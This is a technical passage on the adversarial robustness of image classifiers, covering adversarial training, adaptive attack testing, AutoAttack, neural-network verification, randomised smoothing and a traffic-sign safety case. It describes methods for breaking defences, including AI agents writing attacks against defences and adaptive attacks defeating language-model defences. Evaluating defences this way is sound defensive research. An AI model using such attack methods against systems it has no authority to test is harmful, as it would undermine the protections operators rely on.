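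Adversarial training takes a lot of computation. With a ten-step attack, each training step needs about nine times as much as an ordinary one. Wu and colleagues got their best result by training a larger network for five times as many passes, which raised robust accuracy from 71.31% to 74.97%. At their reported speed, and counting 50,000 images as one pass, the run would take about 43 hours on a large cluster of Google's AI chips, even though the images are only 32 by 32 pixels and fall into ten classes.

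A developer therefore has to settle several things before training starts, and each leaves something for an assessor to check.

| Choice | Current practice on CIFAR-10 | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Attack used in training | about ten PGD steps | a one-step attack can leave the network open to PGD |
| Budget | the one the network will face, usually 8/255 | too small misses real attacks, and too large makes some labels wrong |
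| β in TRADES | 3 to 5 | a value that suits one design may not suit another |
| Network size and data | grow together, with mostly generated images | too large a network wastes computing, and poor images limit the result |
| When to stop | best copy on held-back images, or the end if data are plentiful | robust overfitting, or choosing on the test set |

### A ceiling near 90%

The fitted formula predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off at about 90%, even with unlimited computing power and perfect generated images. Reaching that level by scale alone would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest graphics processors available in 2024. Better methods could change this, because the formula describes only one way of training one family of networks.

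The researchers ran the human study described earlier to find out what sets the limit. In 39% of the 727 attacked images that they rejected as invalid, the attack had produced a recognisable picture of something else, and most participants gave the same wrong answer as the network.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would score 90.46% on the full set of attacked images, which is close to the predicted ceiling. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because there were only three human raters, all members of the research team. The estimate also assumes that they would have correctly classified all 7,371 images that the network got right, which they never saw. It implies that they averaged about 64% on the images they did see. The attack was designed to fool the network, and one aimed at people might lower their score further. However, the raters also made mistakes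 on the unaltered versions, so the attack did not cause all of their errors.

If 727 of the 10,000 test images are invalid because they have lost their correct label, a classifier that answers sensibly will score at most about 93%. Leaving these images out raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. With or without them, a large gap remains between the network and the people. The 93% ceiling applies only to this budget and these tiny pictures, and a smaller budget should leave fewer labels in doubt.

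### The current record

The most robust CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's comparison, with 75.28% robust accuracy, uses MeanSparse, a 2024 technique that makes the internal features of an already trained network sparser. The network has the same design as the one from Bartoldson and colleagues, which reached 73.71%, so adversarial training probably accounts for nearly all of its robustness and MeanSparse for the remaining roughly 1.6 percentage points. MeanSparse itself counts as mitigation under the four questions used earlier to classify methods.

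The vision transformer that Wu and colleagues published in 2025 is nearly as robust and clearly more accurate. Bunzel's comparison, which covers RobustBench entries up to 2024, does not include it. The table compares the two approaches, with a separate network for each benchmark. CIFAR-100 has the same kind of pictures as CIFAR-10 but divided into 100 classes.

| Benchmark | MeanSparse: clean, robust | Vision transformer: clean, robust |
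|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.6%, 75.28% | 95.76%, 74.97% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.51%, 87.28% | 97.00%, 86.06% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.13%, 44.78% | 82.45%, 44.07% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.80%, 62.12% | not given |

MeanSparse has the highest recorded robustness in every row, but most operators would be better off with the transformer. On the first benchmark, the transformer misclassifies about 31 more of the 10,000 attacked images than MeanSparse but correctly classifies about 216 more of the unaltered ones. On CIFAR-100, its clean accuracy is more than seven points higher.

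### The price in clean accuracy

Bunzel's VanillaBench, from July 2026, subtracts an ordinary network's clean accuracy from each robust network's. The difference depends heavily on which ordinary network Bunzel uses. The table gives the average loss in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Robust networks | Against the best ordinary network | Against the median one | Against the same or a similar design |
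|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 98 | 12.0 | 11.4 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 20 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 38 | 29.5 | 24.3 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 30 | 17.9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |

The comparison with the best network shows how much accuracy a buyer who could install any network would give up by choosing a robust one. The last column shows how much accuracy is lost through adversarial training itself. Bunzel also compares each robust network with the best ordinary one of its year, but this hardly changes the result, because ordinary networks had already come close to today's best scores by 2020 on CIFAR-10 and by 2022 on ImageNet.

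These averages include many old networks. For the ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks under the ℓ∞ budget, the average loss against the best ordinary network is 5.85 points, about half the figure for all 98. On CIFAR-100 the top ten still lose 21 points, so the loss measured on ten easy classes is a poor predictor of the loss on a harder task.

The last column is also inexact. Bunzel found a published score for the same design in only 90 of 184 cases and used a related design for the rest. One MeanSparse network appears to be 0.17 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart, but the counterpart is a smaller network from a 2016 paper. On ImageNet, where every design matches, one robust network scores 0.39 points higher than its counterpart. The ordinary scores there come from an older training recipe, although a better one was available, so neither result shows that a network became robust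 without losing accuracy.

### Threats outside the training set of changes

Adversarial training protects against the changes in S but may not protect against others. When Mądry and colleagues tested their networks at other budgets, accuracy held up at every budget below the one used in training, but on handwritten digits it dropped sharply just above that budget. A network trained for a budget of 8 levels should not be described as robust at 10 until someone has tested it at 10.

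Changes of a different kind are harder still. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) laid semi-transparent geometric patterns over ImageNet pictures and retrained three copies of a standard network with such patterns on half of the training images. The networks became better at handling patterns with new shapes, but not patterns in new colours. Six human volunteers sorted pictures into ten classes with more than 93% accuracy, even when the pattern was at its strongest.

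Zimmerli and colleagues limited neither the size of the change nor its visibility, so their test is closer to a sticker on a road sign than to the usual small-norm attack. A sign reader trained on black and white stickers may not cope with red ones. It is safer to include every colour, shape and position that matters in S before training, although nobody can list everything a vandal might try.

Scale gives some general protection. Across 36 networks that had not trained on these patterns, Zimmerli and colleagues found that the average success rate of attacks fell by about 13 points with a tenfold increase in model size, but by only about 3 points with a tenfold increase in training data. Larger networks also tended to have more training data, so these figures do not cleanly separate the two effects.

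### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

Many researchers hold that a network must give up some accuracy to become robust, partly on mathematical grounds. Zhang, Xing and their co-authors give a simple example in which the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into strips of width ε that belong alternately to two classes. A classifier that follows the strips is always right on unaltered inputs, but an attacker can push any input into the next strip, so its robust accuracy is zero. A classifier that always gives the same answer is less accurate but more robust, because it is right half the time with or without an attack.

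The example is sound, but it depends on a budget large enough to reach the other class. An input that moves into the next strip belongs to the other class, so its original label is no longer correct and the change does not create an adversarial example in the usual sense. If inputs of different classes are always more than 2ε apart, the conflict disappears, because a classifier could give every point within ε of a real input that input's label and be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. CIFAR-10 at 8/255 falls between these cases, since the attack turned some test images into convincing pictures of another class but left most recognisable.

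This argument shows only that a perfect classifier can exist, and training may not be able to find it. Experiments give more practical evidence of a trade-off. Each increase of β in TRADES lowered clean accuracy and raised robust accuracy, and none of the 186 networks in VanillaBench matches the clean accuracy of the best ordinary network.

But the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy is not fixed. From 2017 to 2025, the leading CIFAR-10 results rose from 87.3% clean and 45.8% robust accuracy to 95.76% and 74.97%. More generated images, larger networks and longer training each raised both figures. Raising β also does not always trade clean accuracy for robust accuracy. When Wu and colleagues raised it from 3 to 6, clean accuracy fell from 94.35% to 93.07% and robust accuracy fell from 71.31% to 70.69%.

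Early reports that adversarial training improves clean accuracy, such as the gain of about half a point that Shaham and colleagues found, do not rule out a trade-off between robustness and accuracy, because they used weak one-step attacks, which are easier for a network to resist. The evidence is consistent with a trade-off that exists for a given network, dataset and amount of computing, but shrinks as these improve. Whether it would ever reach zero is unknown. A fairer measurement would train the same design on the same generated images, once with attacks and once without. Bunzel lists training ordinary versions of the robust designs as future work. Until someone does so, a buyer can reasonably assume a loss of 5.9 points, the gap between the record robust network and the best ordinary one, but this gap does not measure how much robustness itself must reduce accuracy.

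## Checking a defence with attacks and proofs

Testers can rarely calculate a network's robust accuracy exactly, but they can use attacks and proofs together to confine it to a range. Suppose a tester has 100 images. The network mislabels 30 of them, either unaltered or under attack, so its robust accuracy is at most 70%. Proofs show that it labels 54 others correctly under every allowed change, so its robust accuracy is at least 54%. The remaining 16 images are undecided. A stronger attack might cause the network to mislabel some of them, and a more precise proof method might show that it labels others correctly under every allowed change.

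The attacks and proofs must use the same network, images, norm and perturbation budget. If an attack succeeds on an image that a proof covers, one of them contains an error, so running both can also reveal bugs. The range describes only these 100 images. For new images of the same kind, sampling error adds about 10 percentage points on either side, or about one point with 10,000 images.

The gap between the accuracy that proofs guarantee and the accuracy measured under attack can be very small. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) attacked a handwritten-digit network that its developers had trained to be easy to verify. With a budget of 0.3, proofs guaranteed correct classification for 93.32% of the test images, and the network still classified 93.96% correctly under attack, so only 64 images in 10,000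 were undecided. The developers' own attacks had given a figure of 96.38%, which was too high by at least 2.4 points. Such a small gap is unusual, and Croce and colleagues note that the gap tends to be widest for networks that were not trained to be easy to verify.

### A procedure for adaptive testing

The upper figure is only as good as the attacks behind it. Carlini and colleagues consider tests against an attacker who is unaware of the defence to be of very limited use, and their guide and the work of Athalye and colleagues suggest the following procedure:

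1. Write down the threat model, and get the defence's code and trained weights from its developers. Athalye's team spent five times as long rebuilding the nine defences in their study as testing them.
2. Work out why existing attacks might fail on this defence, and change them accordingly. Run each attack through the whole system, including any detector or cleaning step.
3. Add attacks of different kinds: one that uses gradients, one that sees only the scores, one that sees only the final label, and one that uses examples made on a similar network.
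4. Double the number of steps until the attacks stop breaking more images.
5. Raise the budget until accuracy falls to the level of guessing.
6. Count an image as broken if any of the attacks broke it.
7. If the developers change the defence, design a new attack for the new version.

Steps 4 and 5 test the attack itself. If the network still does better than guessing when the budget is large enough to make every picture the same grey, the attack is faulty.

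Averages can hide the warning signs of gradient masking, such as a black-box attack beating a white-box one. Suppose a gradient-based attack succeeds on 60 of 100 images and a gradient-free one succeeds on 50. These totals look normal, but if 20 of the 50 are images that the gradient-based attack missed, it is failing on at least 20 images that can be broken, and the tester should find out why. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend comparing attacks image by image. They also suggest trying at least 10,000 random changes per image, which should succeed less often than a working white-box attack.

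Another bad sign is a test that uses only the attack the developers trained against, or several nearly identical attacks. A report that omits clean accuracy is also suspect, since a defence can gain robustness by misclassifying more ordinary images. Carlini and colleagues warn against treating such a list as a pass-or-fail test. They expect that some useless defences would satisfy every item, and they note that Mądry's adversarial training, one of the strongest defences known, fails at least one.

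Developers sometimes object that a real attacker would not know some detail of the defence. Carlini and colleagues accept treating a detail as secret only if the defender can easily replace it and the attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. Fresh random noise for every input meets both conditions. A fixed list of numbers added to the network's outputs fails the second, because an attacker can compare the outputs with the expected ones and subtract the difference.

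Results still depend heavily on whether the attack is standard or adaptive. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested defences for AI agents that read web-shop pages. With JPEG compression as the defence, accuracy was 40.0% against an attacker who did not know about it and 8.3% against one who did. The test was small, but the uncertainty ranges (28.3–51.7% and 1.7–16.7%) do not overlap.

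### Thirteen defences that had passed adaptive tests

By 2020 nearly all new defences came with an adaptive test, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined whether these tests were good enough. From three leading conferences they chose 13 defences, each of which illustrated a different idea, and their attacks reduced the accuracy of all 13 substantially below the reported figures. The developers agreed that the attacks worked in 12 cases and did not reply in the other.

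Nearly all of the 13 teams had tried an adaptive attack, but many had reused one that defeated an earlier defence without considering what needed to change. Tramèr and colleagues used existing techniques in attacks that were simpler than the ones they replaced. They attacked the complete defence where possible. If a defence had many parts, they looked for the one or two whose failure would defeat the whole defence.

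A common mistake was to give the attack a poor loss function. Suppose an attacker must fool a classifier without triggering a detector, and ranks each candidate image by the classifier's loss minus the detector's score. An image with a loss of 9 and a detector score of 4 gets a total of 5, while an image with a loss of 2 and a detector score of 0 gets a total of 2. If the detector flags any image with a score of 1 or more, only the second image is a successful attack, but the first has the higher total. More steps or restarts would not help, because even a perfect search would return the wrong image. Tramèr and colleagues call such a loss inconsistent. For several detectors they used a simpler objective, altering the attacked image until the network's internal features for it matched those for an ordinary image of another class.

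One of the 13 defences, k-winners-take-all by Xiao and colleagues, replaces the usual activation function in each layer with one that keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the input can alter which values are kept, so the network's output changes abruptly and its gradients are useless for finding nearby adversarial examples. The developers intended this effect, which is a form of gradient masking.

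Several teams had also combined their defence with adversarial training and reported that the combination was stronger than either method alone. Many of these combinations turned out to be less robust than adversarial training alone. If the defence interferes with the attack that generates the training examples, the network learns from weak ones.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Designing a new attack for every defence takes time and skill, so researchers also need a standard test that is hard to get wrong. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein built for this purpose, runs four attacks with fixed settings:

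- **APGD with the ordinary loss.** This version of PGD chooses its own step size. It starts with steps of twice the budget and checks its progress at set points. It halves the step if fewer than three-quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, and then continues from the best point so far.
- **APGD with the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss.** This attack aims at nine wrong labels in turn.
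- **FAB.** This attack looks for the smallest change that alters the label.
- **Square Attack.** This black-box attack makes random changes and keeps those that help, using up to 5,000 queries per image and no gradients.

The DLR loss deals with the problem that ruined early tests of defensive distillation. For a correctly classified image it is

−(highest score − second-highest score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

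With scores of 5, 3 and 1, the loss is −2/4 = −0.5. If a defence multiplies every score by 100, as distillation roughly did, the loss is still −0.5.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks with no random element. For 48 of them, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported. The difference was more than 10 points in 13 cases and more than 30 points in eight. The next table shows the robust accuracy of three CIFAR-10 networks at a budget of about 8/255: Mądry's adversarially trained network, one by Pang and colleagues, and k-winners-take-all.

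| Attack | Mądry | Pang | k-winners-take-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, ordinary loss | 44.75% | 89.48% | 39.99% |
| APGD, DLR loss | 44.28% | 0.00% | 32.34% |
| FAB | 44.75% | 0.00% | 79.28% |
| Square Attack | 53.10% | 35.82% | 20.44% |
| All four combined | 44.04% | 0.00% | 18.50% |
| Reported by the developers | 47.04% | 31.4% | 52.4% |

On Mądry's network, the three attacks that use gradients agree to within half a percentage point, and the black-box attack does worse, as expected. On the other two networks, the attacks' results vary widely, which is a sign of a problem. A tester who used only APGD with the ordinary loss would have measured a robust accuracy of 89.48% for Pang's network, when the true figure is zero. On k-winners-take-all, FAB broke no images and the black-box attack did best.

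AutoAttack also overestimated the robustness of the k-winners-take-all defence. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack from 30 random starting points instead of one, accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. They then added a warning that appears if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient attacks. A tester who sees the warning should design an adaptive attack.

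RobustBench, the public ranking that uses AutoAttack, accepts only networks on which the test is likely to be reliable. A network must have gradients that are generally not zero and must always give the same output for the same input. It also must not solve an optimisation problem while classifying, because calculating gradients through one is difficult or takes a great deal of computation. Developers have to publish a paper and share the trained weights with the organisers, who run the test themselves. The organisers also accept results from other attacks and list the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has found.

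According to Bunzel, RobustBench is still the most widely used benchmark of its kind, but its entry rules exclude whole families of defences. Diffusion purifiers and randomised smoothing don't qualify because both add random noise. Developers who report a purifier's robust accuracy "under AutoAttack" are therefore using the test outside the conditions that RobustBench set for it, which may help explain why stronger attacks lowered the purifiers' scores so much. Croce and colleagues admit that the rules may bias the ranking, but prefer that to listing greatly inflated figures.

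### Automating the attacker

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own. A year later, *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) challenged this by breaking existing adaptive attacks into reusable parts and having a program search for the best combination for each defence. On 10 of 24 defences, the program found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and on the rest it did about as well or better. A fixed set of attacks therefore misses many adversarial examples that existing techniques can find. But the program can only recombine parts that people have given it.

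AI agents can in principle go further, since they can read a defence's code and write an attack for it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests how well they do this on 75 defences. Fifty-one are real research implementations from 46 papers, and 24 are tidy versions that Google researchers wrote for a self-study course. An agent gets the code and 1,000 images, and must return altered images within the budget. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals.

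The agent first gets the defence to run, then makes it possible to calculate gradients, tries FGSM and finally extends this to PGD. Of the 51 real defences, an agent based on the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 running, obtained gradients for 22, carried out FGSM on 13 and completed PGD on 11, all of which it broke. Many failures were unrelated to robustness. None of the agents broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the programming library TensorFlow, because they kept calling functions that version lacks.

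The version of the benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), includes newer agents.

| Agent | Exercise-style defences broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 score almost the same on the exercises, but Opus 4 breaks more than twice as many real defences. A score on exercises is therefore a poor guide to how well an agent can attack a real system. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and later models, which are much better at programming, can probably break more of the real defences.

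An agent's successful attack is useful evidence for an assessor, because anyone can check the altered images by running them through the defence. A failed attack is weak evidence, since the cause may be an old library. Testing is also cheap enough to repeat, at $0.51 to $3.74 per defence in the earlier version of the benchmark. The team may have run some defences with poor settings, so a successful attack in the published results does not settle whether the original defence works.

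Language-model defences have fared no better, as *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found when adaptive testing defeated 12 well-known ones.

### Searching a finished network

The three search tools that Zhang and Li classified under "detecting" show how a search for adversarial examples can become a proof that none exist.

Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska treated the search for adversarial examples as a game. One player picks a distinctive part of the picture, such as a corner or an edge, and the other picks which pixels to change there and how. A program plays the game many times using Monte Carlo tree search, a method common in board-game programs, and favours moves that have led to small changes that fool the network. The attack is black-box because it needs only the network's outputs. Like any attack, it can find an adversarial example but cannot prove that none exists.

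Wu, Wicker and their co-authors used a similar game to find upper and lower bounds on the largest distance within which an image has no adversarial example. Each adversarial example found in the game gives an upper bound. The lower bound relies on a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the network's scores can change. If every point on a fine enough grid keeps its label by a sufficient lead, the points in between must keep it too, so checking a finite number of points is enough to cover infinitely many. But the grid can be too large to check. Even with two possible settings for each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture, it has more than 10⁹²⁴ points. The guarantee is therefore practical only when the search covers a few features of the picture or the bounds rule out most of the grid.

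DeepSafe groups training inputs that share a label into clusters, draws a region around each cluster and uses the verification program Reluplex to check whether any point in the region gets a different label. If Reluplex finds one, DeepSafe can try a smaller region. A successful proof covers every input in the region, including ones nobody has collected, which is an advantage over proofs about individual test images. New inputs may still fall outside all of the regions.

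### Exact proofs with Reluplex

A very small network is enough to show how such proofs work. It has one input, x, which starts at 0, and the attacker may move it anywhere between −1 and 1. Two hidden units calculate h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, −x). The function max(0, v), called ReLU, is one of the most common in neural networks. The correct class leads the other by

lead = 1.5 − h₁ − h₂.

One of the two units is always zero and the other is at most 1, so the lead never falls below 0.5 and the network is robust. A verification program has to prove this without being given the pattern.

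Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues published in 2017, looks for a counterexample, here an allowed x with a lead of zero or less. A ReLU unit is either off, with an output of zero, or on, with an output equal to its input. In each case everything is linear, and standard methods can solve the problem exactly:

- If x is zero or more, the lead is 1.5 − x. It reaches zero only at x = 1.5, which is outside the budget.
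- If x is zero or less, the lead is 1.5 + x. It reaches zero only at x = −1.5, also outside.

The proof is that no counterexample exists in either case. Given enough time, this method always finds either a proof or an adversarial example for a ReLU network.

The number of cases to check can double with every unit. Katz and colleagues tried Reluplex on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU units each, so there could be up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations. Reluplex avoids most of them by delaying the choice between a unit's "on" and "off" cases. It first treats each unit's input and output as separate numbers and solves the linear part of the problem with the simplex method, a standard technique from the 1940s. It then adjusts the numbers wherever a unit's output doesn't match its input, and splits the problem into the two cases only if the mismatch keeps recurring. Reluplex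 could handle networks with a few hundred units, but not large image classifiers.

### Bound propagation

A faster approach calculates limits on each unit's possible values, layer by layer. The simplest version keeps a lowest and a highest value for each unit. In the small network, h₁ and h₂ both lie between 0 and 1, so the lead is at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. This limit is too loose to prove that the lead stays positive, because it allows for both units reaching 1 together, which cannot happen.

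Linear bound propagation keeps track of how each unit depends on the input. Over the range from −1 to 1, a straight line lies above each ReLU curve:

h₁ ≤ (x + 1) / 2 and h₂ ≤ (1 − x) / 2.

Adding the two limits cancels x and leaves h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1. The lead is therefore at least 0.5, which proves robustness without splitting the problem into cases. In a deep network the lines are looser, and the errors build up from one layer to the next. The program may then fail to prove that a robust network is robust. A failed proof does not show that an adversarial example exists, so the image remains undecided.

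The strongest current tools combine bounds with splitting. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes how α,β-CROWN does this. It uses gradients to adjust the bounding lines until the bounds are as tight as it can make them. If that doesn't settle the question, it splits the problem, for instance into one case where a unit is on and another where it is off, and calculates new bounds for each part. It can stop working on a part as soon as the bounds prove it safe. Graphics processors can handle many parts at once. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN also uses an exact method, mixed integer programming.

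### The verification competition

VNN-COMP has compared verification tools every year since 2020. In 2025 eight teams entered, one withdrew, and the remaining seven tools finished in this order: α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT, CORA, NNV, nnenum and SobolBox. The competition used 16 regular sets of problems and nine additional ones. A tool scored 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample, 0 for running out of time and −150 for a wrong answer. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the next round, held in Lisbon, in which the organisers again ran all the tools on standard hardware.

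The problems in 2025 ranged from the 300-unit aircraft networks to a set named after VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier whose standard version has about 138 million weights. That range doesn't show that the tools can prove an ImageNet classifier robust in general, because a problem on a large network can be easy if the attacker may change only a few pixels. A large budget can also make a problem on a small network hard. An assessor who reads that a tool "scales to" a network of a certain size should ask for how many images it proved robustness, at what budget and in how much time.

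The scores also do not fully establish that the tools are correct, because in most cases nobody knows the right answer in advance. If two tools disagree, the organisers take the counterexample from the tool that reported a violation and run it through the network. But if every tool wrongly reports a proof, no counterexample appears and they all score points. It is safer to use two tools that work in different ways and also to attack the images they prove robust.

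### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives up on proving anything about the original network, and builds a new classifier for which the proof is easy. The system makes many copies of the received image, adds different random noise to each one, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common label. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise on each colour value, and p is the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, then no change with an ℓ2 size below

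radius = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For p = 0.9 it is 1.28, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is 0.64. For p = 0.5 it is zero, because a label that wins only half the time has no lead to lose.

The formula comes from the case where the network gives the winning label to every point on one side of a flat boundary. If 90% of the noisy copies fall on that side, the image is 1.28 standard deviations, or 0.64, from the boundary. An attacker who moves the image 0.64 straight towards the boundary puts it exactly on the boundary, and half of the copies then get another label. A flat boundary is the worst case. Real networks have boundaries of other shapes, and for the same p the attacker has to move the image at least as far. The proof therefore doesn't depend on the network's design or size, which is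 why it works for networks that are too large for α,β-CROWN.

The system can only estimate p by counting. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, the operator can be 99.9% confident only that p is at least about 0.87, which reduces the radius from 0.64 to about 0.56. Even if all 1,000 copies agree, the radius at σ = 0.5 is at most 1.23. With 100,000 copies it can reach 1.91, but this requires running the network 100,000 times for one picture. Any given guarantee still has a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

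More noise does not always give a larger radius, because noise makes the picture harder to recognise. If p is 0.99 at σ = 0.25, the radius is 0.58. Doubling the noise may lower p to 0.9 and give a radius of 0.64, but doubling it again may lower p to 0.7 and give a radius of only 0.52. Developers usually train the network on noisy images to keep p high.

### How much the proofs cover

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a system labels correctly, with a proof that the label cannot change within the budget. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy. On ImageNet, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% in 2019, when they introduced the radius formula. In 2022 Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues raised this to 71% by using a diffusion model to remove the noise before an ordinary classifier labelled the picture. However, an ℓ2 change of 0.5 is tiny on an ImageNet picture.

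Certified accuracy is lower for the ℓ∞ norm. The best certified CIFAR-10 classifier in Tramèr's comparison had 39% at 4/255, while the strongest adversarially trained networks keep about 75% accuracy under attack at twice that budget. The first figure is a lower bound on one network's robust accuracy and the second is an upper bound for other networks, so the gap between them does not measure how many images have been neither proved robust nor successfully attacked. A buyer still has to choose between a lower figure that no future attack can reduce and a higher one that might fall.

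*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) criticises smoothing because its radii are typically smaller than changes people cannot see, and because it needs a lot of computation. Converting between norms supports the first criticism. On a CIFAR-10 picture, an ℓ2 radius of 0.64 guarantees safety when every value changes by just under 3 levels, well short of the usual 8. On an ImageNet picture, which has about 150,000 values, the same radius covers less than half a level. To cover 8 levels on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the network would have to give the same label to at least 99.975% of noisy copies.

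### What a proof leaves out

Carlini and colleagues point out that proofs usually cover only a particular list of test images. No proof covers every photograph of a stop sign in the way that a cryptographic proof can cover every message. Smoothing and some other methods can calculate a guarantee for each new image as it arrives. Such a guarantee shows that the label is stable, but the label may still be wrong.

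An attacker can exploit this. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes the Shadow Attack, which Ghiasi and colleagues designed against certified defences. The attack changes a picture by far more than the budget, but in ways that look natural, such as a smooth shift in colour. This moves the picture deep into the region of a wrong class, so the system issues a valid guarantee for a wrong label. The attack does not contradict the proof, because the altered picture is outside the budget around the original. But an operator who treats a guarantee as a sign that an input is genuine would accept the altered picture.

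Physical changes also fall outside most proofs. A sticker that covers 5% of a CIFAR-10 picture can change about 154 colour values from one extreme to the other. This is an ℓ2 change of up to 12, about 19 times the radius of 0.64. A proof can cover stickers if its specification lists the possible sizes and positions. The specification would also have to cover viewing angle, lighting and the camera, which are much harder to express as numerical limits.

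The program that runs may differ from the one in the proof. Many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so a very small lead could disappear in use. Some tools, such as PyRAT, allow for rounding. Software may also resize or compress the picture before the network receives it. A proof about the network alone then covers changes to the processed picture, but the attacker controls the original.

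Finally, a tool may prove the wrong statement. Suppose a network takes pixel values from 0 to 255, but the specification gives the budget as 0.031, as it would for values from 0 to 1. The proof then covers changes of only about one-thirtieth of one level, and nearly every image passes. A contradictory specification is worse. In VNN-COMP, a specification describes a counterexample, and the tool reports success if none can exist. If a typing error requires a pixel to be both above 0.5 and below 0.4, no input can meet the description, so the tool correctly reports success even though the result shows nothing about the network. A tester can catch such errors by running the same specification on a network that is certain to fail it. Carlini and colleagues recommend an equivalent check for a new attack, which is to test it on a deliberately broken network.

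## Combining the four kinds of work in a safety case

A proof or a failed attack applies to one network under one threat, but a safety argument has to cover the whole system, including any detector or purifier and the machine's response to an alarm. Combining results from the four groups requires care because new work in one group can make results in another out of date.

### How the groups depend on one another

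Attacks connect the four kinds of work most directly. Testers use PGD to find adversarial examples for a finished network, and developers use it to generate training examples. Testing a network only with the attack used to train it therefore gives little evidence that it is robust.

The survey contains an example of work in one group changing work in another. Defensive distillation is in the mitigating group, and Zhang and Li note that attacks from a paper in the understanding group defeated it. Its inventors then revised it to resist three attacks, two of which came from understanding papers. The failure also changed the explanation for its near-zero gradients from low sensitivity to gradient masking.

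The margin-based detector described earlier raised far fewer false alarms with an adversarially trained network than with an ordinary one. After adversarial training, a larger share of the attacks that still succeed exploit quirks specific to one network. A developer who retrains the network therefore has to reset the detector's threshold and measure its error rates again.

| What changes | What to redo |
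|---|---|
| The threat now includes a new kind of sticker | training, detector tests, attacks and any proofs |
| The developer retrains the network | detector threshold and rates, attacks on the whole system, proofs |
| The developer adjusts only the detector | detector rates and attacks on the whole system |
| Someone publishes a stronger attack | every figure that rests on failed attacks |

Proofs about the network remain valid after the last two changes, which is a practical advantage over attack results. *E-LENS* (2025), a paper on assuring ethical requirements for AI, argues more generally that developers have to keep updating an assurance case as the data and the model's performance change.

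### A safety case for a traffic-sign reader

ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, requires a safety case, which Zhang and Li define as an argument that the safety requirements are complete and that evidence from development satisfies them. For adversarial examples, completeness is often harder to show, because the developer has to list every kind of altered input that matters.

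Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree, with the main claim at the top, narrower claims below it and evidence at the bottom. The AMLAS guidance has reusable safety-case patterns for components that learn from data. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) uses such patterns for a neural network in a vehicle and lists robustness among the properties to verify. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) cites the published example of SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system with a complete safety case.

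The sketch here is for a network that reads traffic signs in a car. All its numbers are invented.

**Claim.** In daylight on urban roads, stickers covering up to 5% of a stop sign make the sign reader give a wrong answer without raising an alarm in at most 5% of attempts.

The threat is an attacker who can print stickers of any colour, study public networks and drive past the sign in a car of the same model. The safety case excludes attackers who can alter the camera's data, because other security measures have to stop them.

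| Step in the argument | Evidence | Group | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The threat description covers real stickers | photographs of defaced signs, printed attacks on a test track | Understanding | colours, shapes and materials that nobody tried |
| The network reads most attacked signs correctly | training on stickers of every listed kind, then adaptive attacks on new signs | Adversarial training | whether a stronger attack exists |
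| Tiny pixel changes cannot alter a confident answer | a calculated Lipschitz bound, and the share of signs with a large enough lead | Mitigating | anything about stickers, which exceed the bound |
| The detector flags most of the remaining errors | attacks on network and detector together, false alarms on ordinary drives | Detecting | attacks that someone designs later |
| The car stays safe after an alarm | road tests of slowing down and checking a stored map | None | signs missing from the map, alarms that a vandal causes on purpose |

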